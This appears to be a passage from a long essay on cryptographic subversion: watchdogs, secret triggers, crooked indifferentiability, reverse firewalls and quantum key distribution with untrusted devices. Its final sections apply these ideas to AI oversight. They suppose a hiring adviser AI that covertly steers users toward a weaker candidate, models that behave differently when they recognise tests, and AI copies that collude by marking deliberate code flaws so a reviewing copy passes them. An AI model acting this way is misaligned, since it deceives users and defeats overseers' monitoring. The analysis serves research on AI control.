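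The theorem is the closest early precedent for the reversal because it drops the assumption that honest parties run the prescribed code. It covers only honest-looking parties, so its scope depends on which tests a party must pass to count as honest-looking. Bellare and colleagues' leaking program looks honest to everyone except a person who holds the attacker's key. If that person's test counts, the program isn't honest-looking and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

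The hiring adviser raises a similar difficulty. A user who never sees the candidates' file can't catch the adviser recommending the weaker candidate, but a tester who supplied the file might.

### Secure or detected

The watchdog model, which Russell, Tang, Yung and Zhou introduced in 2016, makes the tester explicit. In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles*, Bemmann, Berndt and Chen describe it as having become one of the main approaches to subversion. The adversary first supplies the code for a cryptographic scheme. A watchdog, which is a trusted tester with the public specification, then runs the code on inputs of its choice and checks the results against the specification. Finally, the adversary attacks the scheme in an ordinary security game, except that the honest side has to use the adversary's code.

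A scheme is subversion-resistant if there is an efficient watchdog such that, for every efficient adversary, either the watchdog detects the subversion with non-negligible probability or the adversary's chance of breaking the scheme is negligible. The watchdog is chosen before the adversary, so a single testing procedure has to work against every possible subversion. A non-negligible probability can still be small. A fault that shows up in one test in a million counts as detectable, because ten million independent tests would all miss it with a probability of only about 1 in 22,000.

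*Let a Non-barking Watchdog Bite* (Chow, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes two main kinds of watchdog. An offline watchdog tests the code once, before anyone uses it. An online watchdog also reads transcripts of the communications that the code produces in use. Online watchdogs catch more, but someone has to collect and check every transcript. The models also differ in how much the adversary supplies. Under partial subversion the adversary writes only some of the algorithms, while under complete subversion it writes all of them, including the one that generates keys.

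Offline testing works well for a deterministic program whose inputs will come from a known distribution. The watchdog can draw inputs from that distribution and check the answers, and a program that passes enough tests will almost always be right on later inputs of the same kind. Randomised programs are harder to check, as the leaking encryption program shows, but the watchdog can at least run one twice and see whether the outputs match. If they almost never do, the adversary can't predict the next output.

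### Secret triggers

One-off testing fails when the adversary can choose the inputs later. *Correcting Subverted Random Oracles* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving passwords. A computer stores h(α), where α is the administrator's password and h is a hash function, which turns its input into a random-looking string from which the input is hard to recover. When someone tries to log in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored value. Someone who steals the stored value should still be unable to log in.

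Now suppose the adversary wrote the hashing code and hid a random string z in it. The code computes h correctly unless the input begins with z, in which case it returns the rest of the input unchanged. An adversary who steals the stored value can then type z followed by that value and log in without learning the password. If z is 128 bits long, a watchdog that ran a billion random tests a second for a century would have about one chance in 10^20 of finding z.

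A trigger also defeats the unique-ciphertext defence, which assumed that subverted ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. A program could encrypt as specified unless the message equals a secret string, in which case it would output the user's key. Decryption would then fail only for that message, which no tester will try.

In *Immunization against Complete Subversion without Random Oracles* (2021), Ateniese, Francati and colleagues identify where offline testing can be enough. In some security games, the honest side draws every input to the deterministic algorithms from a public distribution that the adversary can't influence. The watchdog can test on that same distribution, so a trigger too rare for it to find is also too rare to affect security. In other games, such as the standard one for digital signatures, the adversary picks the messages and can include the trigger. Researchers have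 found several ways to remove that choice.

One defense is to scramble the input. To send a message m, the user draws a random string u and has the program encrypt u and u ⊕ m separately, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR. The recipient decrypts both and XORs the results to recover m. Each string the program receives is uniformly random, so even an adversary who chose m has only a negligible chance of getting the trigger into the program's input.

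Signatures need more care. If a signature on m consisted of u and separate signatures on u and u ⊕ m, anyone could forge a signature on the all-zero message by using the signature on u twice. Chow and colleagues prevent such forgeries by marking the two halves differently and linking them with a random one-time tag.

Splitting the program into parts also helps. One part produces random bits, and another uses them to make a key or a signature. The second part is deterministic and receives inputs of a known kind, so an offline watchdog can test it properly. The first part never sees the secret key, so it can't choose bits that leak it. Someone trusted must then join the parts together, which is called trusted amalgamation.

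It can also help to make the adversary hand over the code before anyone draws a random challenge, because the code then can't contain a trigger tailored to that challenge. Bemmann and colleagues use this to build signatures that resist complete subversion with only an offline watchdog, and without the idealised hash functions that earlier schemes of this kind needed. However, the signatures are larger and take more computation.

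Bemmann and colleagues also describe "self-guarding", in which the user collects a few genuine signatures on random messages while the honest program is still available. Later, the user has the program sign one of those old messages and a disguised version of the new one, in random order. If the program misbehaves on one of the two, the user notices with probability 1/2. With 20 independent keys, the misbehavior would go undetected about once in a million times. But the user needs a period in which the program is known to be honest.

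An offline watchdog is still not sufficient against programs that keep track of time or of how often they have run, because they can behave perfectly during the test and change later. Online watchdogs can respond to such a change, as can reverse firewalls, which are trusted devices that re-randomise outgoing messages.

### A simulation definition with the adversary's code inside

Russell and colleagues repair bad hash code rather than only detecting it, and their definition of a successful repair, crooked indifferentiability, is a simulation definition. Security proofs often replace a hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary public function that gives an independent random answer to each new input. In ordinary indifferentiability, an observer tries to tell two worlds apart. In the real world, it can query a construction C and the random function H from which C is built. In the ideal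 world, a perfect random function F replaces C, and a simulator replaces H and must make up answers consistent with F.

The crooked version gives the observer a further power:

1. The observer queries H and then writes a subverted version of it, H̃. This code may call H, and it differs from H on at most a negligible fraction of inputs.
2. Once the observer has published the code, someone draws a random string R and publishes that too.
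3. In the real world, C uses only H̃ and R, and the observer may query both C and H. In the ideal world, the observer queries F, while the simulator, which receives R and the code of H̃, answers for H.

The repair succeeds if:

**there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every efficient observer and every H̃ it writes, (C with H̃ and R, H) ≈ (F, S with H̃ and R).**

The simulator needs the code because the observer has it. In the ideal world, the observer can query the simulator for values of H, run H̃ on them, work out what C would have returned, and compare that with F. The simulator can make the two agree only if it can determine how H̃ will use its answers. Giving it the code reveals no secrets, since the adversary wrote the code. *Crooked Indifferentiability Revisited* (2021) restricts the simulator to running the subverted code without reading it.

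Shifting every input by a random string r₁ before hashing it doesn't fix the problem. The shift is meant to stop the adversary from predicting which input will hit the trigger, but R is public. An adversary who planted the trigger z can wait for r₁ and then query z ⊕ r₁, which the shift turns back into z.

Combining two shifted hashes fails too. The adversary makes the first hash return zero when the first half of its input matches a secret string, and the second when the second half does. It can then choose one input that makes both return zero. With 256-bit inputs and 64-bit triggers, the same attack would defeat up to four hashes.

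Russell and colleagues use more hashes than this trick can reach, and then hash the combined result once more:

**h̃_R(x) = h̃₀( h̃₁(x ⊕ r₁) ⊕ … ⊕ h̃_ℓ(x ⊕ r_ℓ) ).**

The central step of their proof shows that, for every input x, at least one of the inner hashes is honest and is not used by the adversary's code when it computes the others. That hash makes the combined value unpredictable, even to someone who knows R. The 2024 proof also fills gaps in a sketch the researchers published in 2018.

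The definition has its own composition theorem, under which any system that is secure with a perfect random function remains secure with the repaired hash. In this theorem the environment writes the subverted code, whereas in Canetti's framework it can only send inputs to an honest party whose program is fixed. *Crooked indifferentiability of the Feistel Construction* (2024) extends the definition from random functions to random permutations, which never map two different inputs to the same output.

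A simulation definition can therefore still hold when the component it describes contains adversarial code. But the code in this case is correct on all but a negligible fraction of random inputs, which testing can confirm because a watchdog would soon notice more frequent errors. The construction removes these rare hidden faults. It does not help with a component that is wrong one time in ten, as an AI adviser might be.

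### Specifications and trusted parts

Each of these results leaves some parts outside the adversary's control.

| Work | What may depart from the specification | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Bellare and colleagues | Encryption | Key generation; correct decryption of every ciphertext |
| Canetti and Ostrovsky | Every uncorrupted party's program, if the others can't catch it | Secure channels |
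| Chow and colleagues, simpler scheme | Key generation and signing | Signature checking; joining the parts |
| Chow and colleagues, full scheme | All the signature algorithms and the hash | Basic operations such as ⊕ and comparison; randomness drawn after the code arrives |
| Bemmann and colleagues | All the signature algorithms | ⊕ and comparison; joining the parts |
| Russell and colleagues | The hash, on a negligible fraction of inputs | ⊕; randomness drawn after the code arrives |

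In the later schemes, the trusted parts are simple enough for a user to write or check. But researchers have still misjudged what testing establishes. Ateniese and colleagues found that one of the original 2016 proofs fails if the adversary can also subvert the random oracle, because an offline watchdog can't detect this subversion.

All of these methods also need a specification of the honest code, and the split-program method needs one for each part. Trained models have no such specification. Even a published specification isn't enough if the adversary influenced it. For example, a watchdog that compared a faithful implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG with the 2006 standard would have found no difference.

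## Can universal composability be rebuilt for parties with subverted code?

Most defences against subversion protect one scheme at a time, so researchers must prove a protected scheme's security again when they use it in a larger protocol. In 2022, *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Magri and colleagues, extended universal composability to subverted parties. Its framework is the closest published work to a full simulation definition that tolerates the reversal. To achieve this, it adds a second device to every party and limits what the replaced code may do.

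### Reverse firewalls

The second device is a reverse firewall, which Ilya Mironov and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz introduced in 2015. Like an ordinary firewall, it sits between a computer and the network, but it protects the owner from the computer rather than the computer from the network. It intercepts each outgoing message and replaces it with an equivalent one that uses fresh randomness.

For example, a firewall can protect against the program that leaks a user's key one bit per ciphertext. If the encryption scheme allows it, the firewall can turn each ciphertext into a fresh ciphertext of the same message. This replaces the hidden bit with a random one, and the recipient can still decrypt the message normally.

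The firewall needs none of the user's keys to do this, but it is another device that an adversary might corrupt. A user would be foolish to install it if a corrupted firewall could do more harm than the subverted program. A definition therefore has to cover corrupted firewalls as well as subverted programs.

### A core with secrets and a firewall without them

Chakraborty and colleagues split each party into a core, which holds the inputs and keys and writes the messages, and a firewall, which holds no secrets and only alters messages on their way in or out. The two communicate only through an ideal functionality, which passes each outgoing message to the sender's firewall before the adversary sees it, and each incoming message to the receiver's firewall before it reaches the core.

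The adversary can corrupt the core and the firewall independently, but the ideal world has only one party for each pair. The model therefore needs a rule that sets that party's status based on whether and how the core and firewall were corrupted.

| Core | Firewall | Party in the ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Honest | Semi-honest | Honest |
| Specious | Honest | Honest |
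| Honest | Malicious | Isolated |
| Specious | Semi-honest | Malicious |
| Specious | Malicious | Malicious |
| Malicious | Honest, semi-honest or malicious | Malicious |

A semi-honest firewall follows its protocol but shows the adversary everything it sees and every random choice it makes. A specious core runs replacement code that no efficient test can distinguish from the honest code. An isolated party has an honest core behind a firewall that can cut it off from the network. Functionalities normally treat an isolated party as malicious, although some can still keep its inputs secret.

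The new guarantee is in the third row. A party with subverted code and a working firewall must be equivalent to an honest party, so the simulator cannot control its inputs or see its secrets. A definition that treated the subverted party as corrupted would not protect it.

The second row prevents a trivial solution. Without it, a designer could move the keys into the firewall, let the firewall run the whole protocol, and ignore the core. Because the protocol must stay secure when the adversary can see inside the firewall, the secrets have to remain in the core.

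Write Wrap(F) for the functionality F together with this table. A protocol π is subversion-resilient if:

**there is an efficient S such that, for every efficient specious E, EXEC(π, A, E) ≈ EXEC(Wrap(F), S, E),**

where A is the dummy adversary. The formula matches ordinary UC emulation except for the word "specious", which limits the environment to certain kinds of replacement code.

### Damage that a firewall can't repair

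The limit is necessary because a firewall cannot repair every kind of bad code. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a zero-knowledge proof, in which the prover holds a witness, which is secret information that shows why the statement is true. Suppose the subverted prover sends a valid proof if the first bit of its witness is 0 and a string of zeros if that bit is 1.

Anyone watching the network learns that bit. The firewall can detect that the zeros are not a proof, but it can't replace them with a valid one, because that would require a witness and the firewall has no secrets. Blocking the message doesn't help, since a missing message reveals the bit just as clearly. A prover that leaked a different bit each time could reveal a 128-bit witness in 128 proofs.

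This impossibility holds however well the firewall is designed, because the missing proof has to come from a component that has the witness, and the only such component behind the firewall is the core that doesn't produce the proof. A firewall can remove the core's choice between two valid messages, but it can't supply a valid message that the core withheld.

However, the cheating prover is easy to catch. Testers who run it on a few witnesses they choose themselves will soon see the zeros. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore assume that the user can test the core against a specification before using it, and that its manufacturer wants to avoid discovery. The firewall then only has to deal with subversion that would pass such tests.

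### Specious subversion and secret triggers

The formal definition is a guessing game between a test T and a distribution D, which is a procedure for producing subverted cores. It runs as follows:

1. Someone fixes the test T.
2. D produces a subverted core and an auxiliary string a, which the subverter keeps.
3. A fair coin decides whether T interacts with the subverted core or the honest one. T can send messages and read replies, but it can't see the core's random choices or rewind the core to an earlier state.
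4. T guesses which core it had.

D is specious if every efficient test guesses correctly with probability at most negligibly above 1/2.

A specious core can still send signals. Suppose the honest core outputs a fresh random string on each request. The subverted core instead keeps a counter that starts at a random value. On each request, it encrypts the counter under a key κ, outputs the result and adds one to the counter. The outputs look random to any test that lacks κ. The subverter, who kept κ as the auxiliary string, decrypts two successive outputs and checks whether the results are consecutive numbers.

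The definition fixes the test before κ is drawn, so the subverter knows something the tester doesn't. If the definition instead examined one fixed program, "every test" would include one with κ built in, which would detect the program. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no single program could be both specious and able to signal.

The definition allows secret triggers for the same reason. Suppose D plants a random 128-bit trigger z in an otherwise honest core. A test that sends q messages finds z with probability at most q/2^128, so D is specious. The definition does not limit what the core does after it receives z. The paper itself mentions that the auxiliary string makes a secret trigger message possible.

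Specious subversion can therefore still be harmful. The definition excludes the prover that sends zeros for half of all witnesses, but it admits one that sends zeros only after receiving a trigger z. The impossibility example applies again once the adversary can deliver z.

The same problem affects a loophole in the model. A core could bypass its firewall by opening another communication channel. Chakraborty and colleagues do not explicitly forbid this, because a test would detect the extra channel and the core would no longer be specious. But a test would not detect a channel that the core opens only after receiving z. They say that a model with stronger subversion would probably have to forbid such channels outright.

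### A sanitised commitment

Commitments are an example of what a firewall can do when a scheme has suitable mathematical structure. A party opens a commitment to a bit by revealing the bit and the randomness it used, so a subverted core could encode a message in its choice of randomness.

The scheme of Chakraborty and colleagues uses four public numbers, g, h, T₁ and T₂, from a group in which certain problems about exponents are hard. The core encodes the bit 1 as u = 1 and the bit 0 as u = −1, picks a random exponent α, and sends the pair

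**B = g^α · T₁^u and H = h^α · T₂^u.**

A toy version works modulo 23, with g = 2, h = 8, T₁ = 4 and T₂ = 16. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so α can be any number from 0 to 10. The core and firewall then do the following:

1. The core commits to 1 with α = 6. It computes B = 2^6 × 4 = 256, which is 3 modulo 23, and H = 8^6 × 16, which is 1. It sends (3, 1).
2. The firewall picks a random β, say 4. It multiplies the first number by 2^4 and the second by 8^4, which gives (2, 2), and sends that instead.
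3. To open the commitment, the core sends the bit 1 and the exponent 6. The firewall changes the exponent to 6 + 4 = 10.
4. The receiver checks that 2^10 × 4 and 8^10 × 16 both equal 2 modulo 23. They do, so it accepts the bit 1.

There are 11 possible commitments to 1, one for each exponent. Because β is uniformly random, the firewall is equally likely to output any of them, whatever exponent the core picked. If the core chose 6 as a signal to an accomplice, the accomplice learns nothing from either (2, 2) or the final exponent, 10. The firewall can refresh the commitment without being given the bit.

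An adversary who can see inside the firewall knows that β was 4, so it can undo this protection by subtracting 4 from 10 to recover the 6. The model therefore treats a party with a specious core and a semi-honest firewall as malicious.

The core could also hide a message in the committed bit itself. If the protocol calls for a random bit, the firewall can flip it at random by inverting both numbers before refreshing them. With β = 4, the pair (3, 1) becomes (13, 2), which opens as 0 with exponent 9. The firewall can do this without learning the bit.

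The ideal functionality must allow this change. In the sanitised version, the core submits a string s, the firewall submits a blinding string r, and the functionality stores s ⊕ r. It sends r to the core and reveals s ⊕ r when the core opens the commitment. If the protocol needs the original string, the firewall sets r to zero and refreshes only the randomness.

For a UC proof, the simulator must also do two things that no real participant can. One is to extract the bit when a malicious party commits, so that it can submit the bit to the functionality. It can extract the bit because it creates the public numbers and knows that h = g^3. For the pair (3, 1), H/T₂ and (B/T₁)^3 both equal 13, which happens only if the bit is 1.

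When an honest party commits, the simulator must send a commitment before it knows the bit. It sets T₂ to 18 instead of 16, which makes T₁ and T₂ the same power of g and h. The pair (18, 13) then opens as 1 with exponent 4 and as 0 with exponent 8. Anyone could spot this change modulo 23, but in groups of realistic size, no efficient program can tell the two setups apart if the standard decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption is true.

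A commitment to a λ-bit string takes 2λ group elements, or 256 for a 128-bit string. Each pair of parties needs its own set of public numbers, but can reuse that set for every bit.

### Strong sanitation

The toy firewall prevents harm that the functionality would forbid, and it also makes a subverted core look like an honest one from the outside. Chakraborty and colleagues call this second property strong sanitation. They define it using an incorruptible core, which ignores any instruction to replace its code. A firewall is strongly sanitising if no efficient environment can tell whether the core behind it accepted the replacement code or ignored it.

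Ordinary emulation requires less. It allows the environment to distinguish a subverted core from an honest one, as long as a simulator interacting with an honest party in the ideal world can reproduce the effect.

Strong sanitation makes proofs much shorter. The analyst can replace every specious core with an incorruptible one, because the change is undetectable, and then ignore subversion in the rest of the proof. If isolated parties count as malicious, only two cases remain. In one, the adversary controls both the core and the firewall. In the other, the core is honest and the firewall is semi-honest. If outsiders also can't tell whether an honest core has a firewall at all, the second case reduces to an honest core with an honest firewall, which leaves an ordinary UC proof.

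For the commitment, the argument in outline is that a specious core must send a well-formed pair, because otherwise a tester could ask it to open the commitment and catch it. The firewall then refreshes that pair perfectly. A trigger z complicates this argument. The environment supplies the core's input, so an environment that has z can tell the core to commit to it. If the core then sends a pair it can't open, the opening fails, which would never happen with an honest core. A tester would have had almost no chance of detecting this beforehand. The definition, read literally, allows such a core, and an argument about what testers can elicit does not cover it.

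Later work deals with some triggers directly. Chakraborty, Magliocco and colleagues (2024), in *Key Exchange in the Post-snowden Era*, state that a specious core may misbehave when it receives a particular message, and their firewalls also blind incoming messages. They study password-authenticated key exchange, in which two people who share a password agree on a strong secret key. Their protocol uses oblivious transfer, in which a receiver learns one of a sender's two strings without revealing which.

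A malicious sender could make one of the strings a trigger for the receiver's core. In the new protocol, the sender's and receiver's firewalls both combine the strings with fresh random ones, so the string that reaches the core is random. Both sides still end up with the same key because the protocol runs in both directions and reuses the same random strings.

Blinding works here because the strings were supposed to be random. It fails for a final step that many key-exchange protocols add, in which each side sends a value to prove it has the right key. Chakraborty, Magliocco and colleagues (2023) explained in a preprint of the work that changing that value would make an honest check fail, while letting it through unchecked would allow a malicious party to trigger the other side's core. The published protocol leaves out this explicit confirmation.

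### From coin tosses to any computation

Once firewalls can sanitise commitments, they can sanitise much larger protocols. In a coin toss among several parties, each core commits to a random string, its firewall blinds the string, and everyone opens their commitments. The result is the XOR of all the blinded strings. A subverted core can choose any string, but the blinded string is still uniformly random. The adversary still sees the result first and decides which parties receive it, because a fair coin toss requires an honest majority.

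The main theorem extends this to general multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a function of their private inputs. It builds on a 1987 method by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for taking a protocol that is secure only if everyone follows the instructions and making it secure even if some parties don't. Each party commits in advance to its input and its random numbers, then attaches to every message a zero-knowledge proof that the message is what the protocol prescribes for that input and those numbers.

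In the sanitised version, a party's random numbers are the XOR of three strings:

- a secret string chosen by the core
- a blinding string chosen by the firewall
- a public string produced by a coin toss among all the parties

Each party gets its own public string. If everyone shared one, two malicious parties could arrange to use identical random numbers.

After this step the core has almost no freedom left, because its input, random numbers and the earlier messages determine its next message. It can't choose among several valid messages to signal an accomplice. Unique ciphertexts removed the same freedom from encryption. The firewall also checks that each statement the core proves refers to the right public string and the right earlier messages, and it refreshes the proofs, whose randomness the core would otherwise choose. The firewall doesn't blind the parties' inputs, because changing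 them would change the answer.

The theorem covers any functionality that has a protocol secure against parties that follow the instructions. Up to n − 1 of the n parties may be openly malicious, and the rest may have specious cores as long as their firewalls are honest. The construction relies on a trusted public setup and the Diffie–Hellman assumption, and it requires the adversary to choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts.

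The framework also has its own composition theorem, so designers can sanitise small protocols separately and combine them. Combining two protocols joins their cores into one larger core and their firewalls into one larger firewall. The theorem requires each part of the larger core to be specious by itself, so it doesn't cover a core that passes every test as a whole but doesn't divide into specious parts. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write such a core.

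### Narrower attacks and narrower goals

The main objection to the 2022 framework is that it changes so much of ordinary UC. *Protection Against Subversion Corruptions via Reverse Firewalls* (Arnold, Berndt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler model that needs no restriction on the environment. In this model, the subverter may replace only the function that supplies a party's random numbers. The replacement can read everything the party knows, including its secrets, but the rest of the code stays honest, so every message remains valid.

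This model sits inside plain UC, and the usual composition theorem applies unchanged. Arnold and colleagues prove that two properties of the firewall are enough to protect an existing UC protocol:

- *Strong transparency*: neither the party behind the firewall nor anyone else can tell that the firewall is there, and the party's code doesn't change.
- *Anti-signalling*: even the subverter can't tell whether the party behind the firewall runs honest or subverted code.

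The first property excludes the 2022 commitment, in which the core has to learn which blinding string its firewall used. The second closely resembles strong sanitation. With both properties, a subverted party behind an honest firewall behaves like an honest party with no firewall, so the designer can reuse the original protocol's security proof. For a commitment scheme, the remaining proof takes one page.

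Arnold and colleagues also count a subverted core with a semi-honest firewall as a semi-honest party instead of a malicious one. The adversary may learn the party's secrets, but the party still follows the protocol.

The two sides disagree about what counts as undetectable. Suppose a core is supposed to commit to a value v but commits to its secret key instead, and later opens that commitment in public. Arnold and colleagues consider this detectable because the user could notice that the opened value isn't v, and they argue that nearly all known subversion attacks change only the randomness. The 2024 key-exchange paper objects that this leaves out a simple attack, in which a core replaces its input with part of its secret state after receiving a trigger. A user who never sees the trigger in testing has no reason to suspect the core before the attack.

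Arnold and colleagues point out that neither model contains the other. Their model lets the subverter replace random numbers with a constant, which the 2022 model excludes because a tester would notice. The 2022 model allows changed inputs, which theirs excludes.

Other researchers have kept the wider class of attacks and concentrated on particular tasks. *Universally Composable Subversion-Resilient Authenticated Key Exchange* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for authenticated key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a key and confirm each other's identity. The method covers cores that leak secrets and cores that respond to triggers, and its firewalls are transparent, which researchers had considered hard to achieve in this setting. The paper also changes the ideal functionality to prevent a party from controlling the resulting key. The old specification lacked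 this protection, which matters when one side's code may be hostile.

Researchers can relax the goal instead. In *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World*, Duverger, Fouque and colleagues (2026) require the firewall only to restore a particular property that the subversion destroyed, such as the secrecy of the agreed key, rather than to stop every leak. Their framework lets the adversary tamper with some components of the implementation but not others. They built a version meant to resist quantum computers and formally verified their protocol with the proof tool CryptoVerif.

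### Would it work for an AI?

Cryptographers designed these models for devices that run protocols, so applying them to an AI is an interpretation. The natural mapping treats the AI as the core and puts a filter between it and everyone else. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on four conditions that the cryptographic cases met.

A core is specious only in comparison with an honest core, and the hiring adviser has no honest core to test against. A company could use an older model it trusts as the reference and compare a new one with it. The guarantee would then be that the new model matches the older one, including its mistakes.

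The standard is also extremely strict. Suppose the new model differs from the reference on one case in a thousand. A tester who tries 5,000 independent cases has a better than 99% chance of seeing a difference, so the new model isn't specious and the theorems don't apply to it. Almost any useful retraining would create a detectable difference like this. A model that passes the tests could still behave differently outside them, because the definition allows secret triggers, and an AI may be able to recognise a test even if nobody planted a trigger.

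The firewall could re-randomise the toy commitment because the commitment had 11 versions with exactly the same meaning, and the firewall could pick one uniformly without knowing what it meant. Ordinary language has no such structure. Another program could paraphrase the adviser's report, but nobody can define the set of reports that mean the same thing, so the program can't choose uniformly from that set. A paraphrase might drop an important qualification or preserve a hidden pattern in the order of the arguments.

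Even a perfect paraphraser would preserve the recommendation. Suppose the adviser chooses between candidates A and B and also makes ten independent two-way choices of wording, so its report can carry 11 bits. The paraphraser randomises the ten bits of wording but leaves the bit that decides who gets the job. Randomising that bit too would remove the last signal but make the advice worthless.

Some AI outputs are better suited to filtering. If a model has to supply a random seed, a filter can XOR it with another random string. If it writes code, a formatter can standardise the spacing and the order of unrelated definitions. These measures narrow hidden channels without changing what the output does, so they don't correct a program that does the wrong thing.

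**A firewall that people can trust.** The commitment firewall does a few multiplications and draws random numbers, so a careful engineer could build one and check it. A filter that understands the adviser's report well enough to rewrite it would probably be another AI model. If that model is also hostile, the adviser and filter together fall in the table's row for a malicious ideal party, and the guarantee no longer holds.

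A more capable trusted component would remove the problem in a different way. Researchers have considered giving each party a third component that the adversary can't subvert. The 2024 key-exchange paper calls this a trivial solution to specious corruption, because the trusted component could run the protocol for the core. Likewise, someone with a trusted system that could judge both candidates well wouldn't need the adviser.

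In the 2022 model, the firewall sits between the core and the network, but the core exchanges inputs and outputs with its own user directly, so an AI's advice to its user would never pass through the firewall. An analyst could treat the user as a separate party on the other side of the firewall, but the firewall would then have to sanitise the advice itself.

The adviser's inputs raise a similar problem. In oblivious transfer, a firewall can blind an incoming string because the string only has to be random, but the adviser has to read the candidates' file, and any phrase in it could be a trigger. A trigger could also be a fact that nobody sent as a signal, such as a mention of a year after the AI's training ended or the AI's access to a bank account. A filter that hid such facts would often hide what the AI needs to do its work.

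A subverted encryption program does harm when an outside accomplice reads a message that the program has hidden in its ciphertexts. Without an accomplice, the ciphertexts are harmless and the user gets exactly the service the specification promised. Reverse firewalls work by stopping the hidden message from reaching the accomplice.

The adviser that recommends B needs no accomplice, because the user believes the recommendation and hires the weaker candidate. The message leaks no secret, and its harmful content is its plain meaning. The narrower model of Arnold and colleagues excludes this case because its subverter can influence only which valid message a party sends. The wider model covers a recommendation that is changed only on a secret trigger, but the firewall has no better recommendation to substitute, just as it lacked the witness needed to replace the missing proof.

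An AI might also have accomplices, such as other copies of itself. If one copy writes code and another reviews it, the first could mark a deliberate flaw with an agreed pattern of variable names so that the second lets it through. A filter that renames the variables before the review would remove that signal, much as the commitment firewall removes a chosen exponent. But the copies could still coordinate without the signal, because the second can recognise the flaw itself, which the filter leaves in the code.

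## Does the guarantee last when an untrusted device is used again?

Unlike watchdogs and reverse firewalls, device-independent quantum key distribution doesn't depend on a specification of the honest code. It lets two people, Alice and Bob, create a shared secret key with devices that may come from the eavesdropper, Eve. They check only the devices' outputs. Under a few assumptions about their laboratories, this is enough to make one key secure, but the guarantee can fail if they use the same devices again.

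In ordinary quantum key distribution, Alice and Bob measure quantum particles sent over a channel Eve can tamper with, and her interference shows up as errors. The security proofs hold even if Eve has unlimited computing power, but they assume that the devices work as specified. *The future of secure communications* (Ghoreishi, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that several groups have demonstrated weaknesses in real systems, and attributes these to imperfect hardware rather than quantum theory. Device-independent protocols drop the assumption that the devices work as specified.

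### A test that ordinary devices fail

The CHSH test, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, is a game for two devices that can't communicate with each other. In each round, Alice gives her device a random bit x and Bob gives his a random bit y. Each device answers with a bit. The devices win if their answers match, except when x and y are both 1, in which case the answers must differ.

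Ordinary devices can do no better than follow lists of answers prepared in advance. Suppose Alice's device answers a₀ when x is 0 and a₁ when x is 1, and Bob's answers b₀ or b₁ in the same way. To win every round, they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. But the three equalities force a₁ to equal b₁. Any lists therefore lose on at least one of the four input combinations, so the devices win at most 75% of the time. Quantum devices can win about 85% of the time, according to *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021), a review by Christopher Portmann and Renato Renner. These devices measure entangled particles, and the results can be correlated in ways that no prepared lists can reproduce.

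Physicists usually convert the winning probability p into a score, C = 8p − 4. Ordinary devices score at most 2, and quantum devices at most 2√2, or about 2.83.

A high score limits what Eve can know. If the devices were reading from lists, Eve could have kept a copy. A score above 2 shows that they can't be doing so in every round, so some of the answers are unpredictable even to the person who built the devices. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Complementarity Approach to Device-Independent Security*, derive a bound on the information Eve can have. Over a long run, it is at most h(q) bits for each bit of raw key, where

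**q = ½ − ½√((C/2)² − 1) and h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).**

h(q) falls from 1 when C is 2, where Eve may know everything, to 0 at the quantum maximum, where she knows nothing. When C is 2.61, h(q) is about 0.40. Alice and Bob then use privacy amplification, which hashes the raw key into a shorter one that Eve knows almost nothing about.

### What the users still have to trust

Barrett, Colbeck and Kent (2013), in *Memory Attacks on Device-Independent Quantum Cryptography*, list what Alice and Bob need besides the devices:

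- sealed laboratories, which let information in or out only when the protocol allows it
- private random numbers for choosing the test questions
- an ordinary computer that each of them trusts
- a classical channel that Eve can read but can't use to impersonate either of them

Without sealed laboratories, a device could pass the CHSH test honestly and then send its results to Eve by radio. The questions must be random because devices that had them in advance could fake a high score with prepared answers.

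Trusting the computer may also be unrealistic. Curty and Lo (2018) point out in *Foiling covert channels and malicious classical post-processing units in quantum key distribution* that different companies often design, manufacture and package a single chip, which gives an attacker several chances to tamper with it.

With these assumptions, *Security in Quantum Cryptography* gives a real-versus-ideal definition, using a framework related to universal composability. In the ideal world, a functionality gives Alice and Bob the same random key. Eve can stop them from getting a key, but can't learn it. A protocol is secure up to an error ε if:

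**for every pair of devices D there is a simulator S such that (protocol with D) ≈ε (ideal key with S).**

Here ≈ε means no observer can tell the two worlds apart with an advantage greater than ε. The simulator may depend on the devices, but one must exist for every pair, including devices that Eve designed. The definition therefore places no limit on how far the devices depart from honest ones, whereas the subversion frameworks had to exclude code that a tester could detect. Badly behaved devices are harmless because they fail the CHSH test, which makes Alice and Bob abort.

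The guarantee covers access to the devices only while the protocol is running. The review makes no security claim about reusing the devices and describes how to reuse them as an open question.

### Leaking yesterday's key

Barrett and colleagues showed why this matters. Suppose Alice and Bob create a key on day 1 and use the same devices to create another on day 2. Eve built Alice's device, and the attack works as follows:

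1. On day 1, the device behaves honestly but secretly records its raw data. Alice and Bob publicly announce how they correct errors and which hash function they use for privacy amplification. Eve learns these functions but not the data, so the key is still secret.
2. On day 2, Eve hides a description of the functions in the quantum signals she sends to Alice's device. The device can now compute the day 1 key.
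3. Eve also tells the device to output particular key bits in particular rounds. For example, it might output the fifth bit of the key in round 17.
4. Alice publishes a random sample of her device's outputs so that Bob can calculate the CHSH score. Whenever the sample includes one of the chosen rounds, Eve learns a bit of the day 1 key.

Alice herself publishes the leaked bits as part of the test meant to protect her, and the device never sends anything out of the laboratory.

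Suppose day 2 has a million rounds and Alice publishes a tenth of the results. If the device cheats in 10,000 rounds, about 1,000 of those will be in the published sample, so Eve learns about 1,000 bits of the old key. These bits make up only about 1% of the sample. They are unrelated to Bob's answers, so they add nothing to the score on average, and a perfect score falls from 2.83 to about 2.80. In an example protocol that Barrett and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob abort only if the score is below 2.5, so the device could cheat in a tenth of the rounds, leaking about 10,000 bits, and still score about 2.55.

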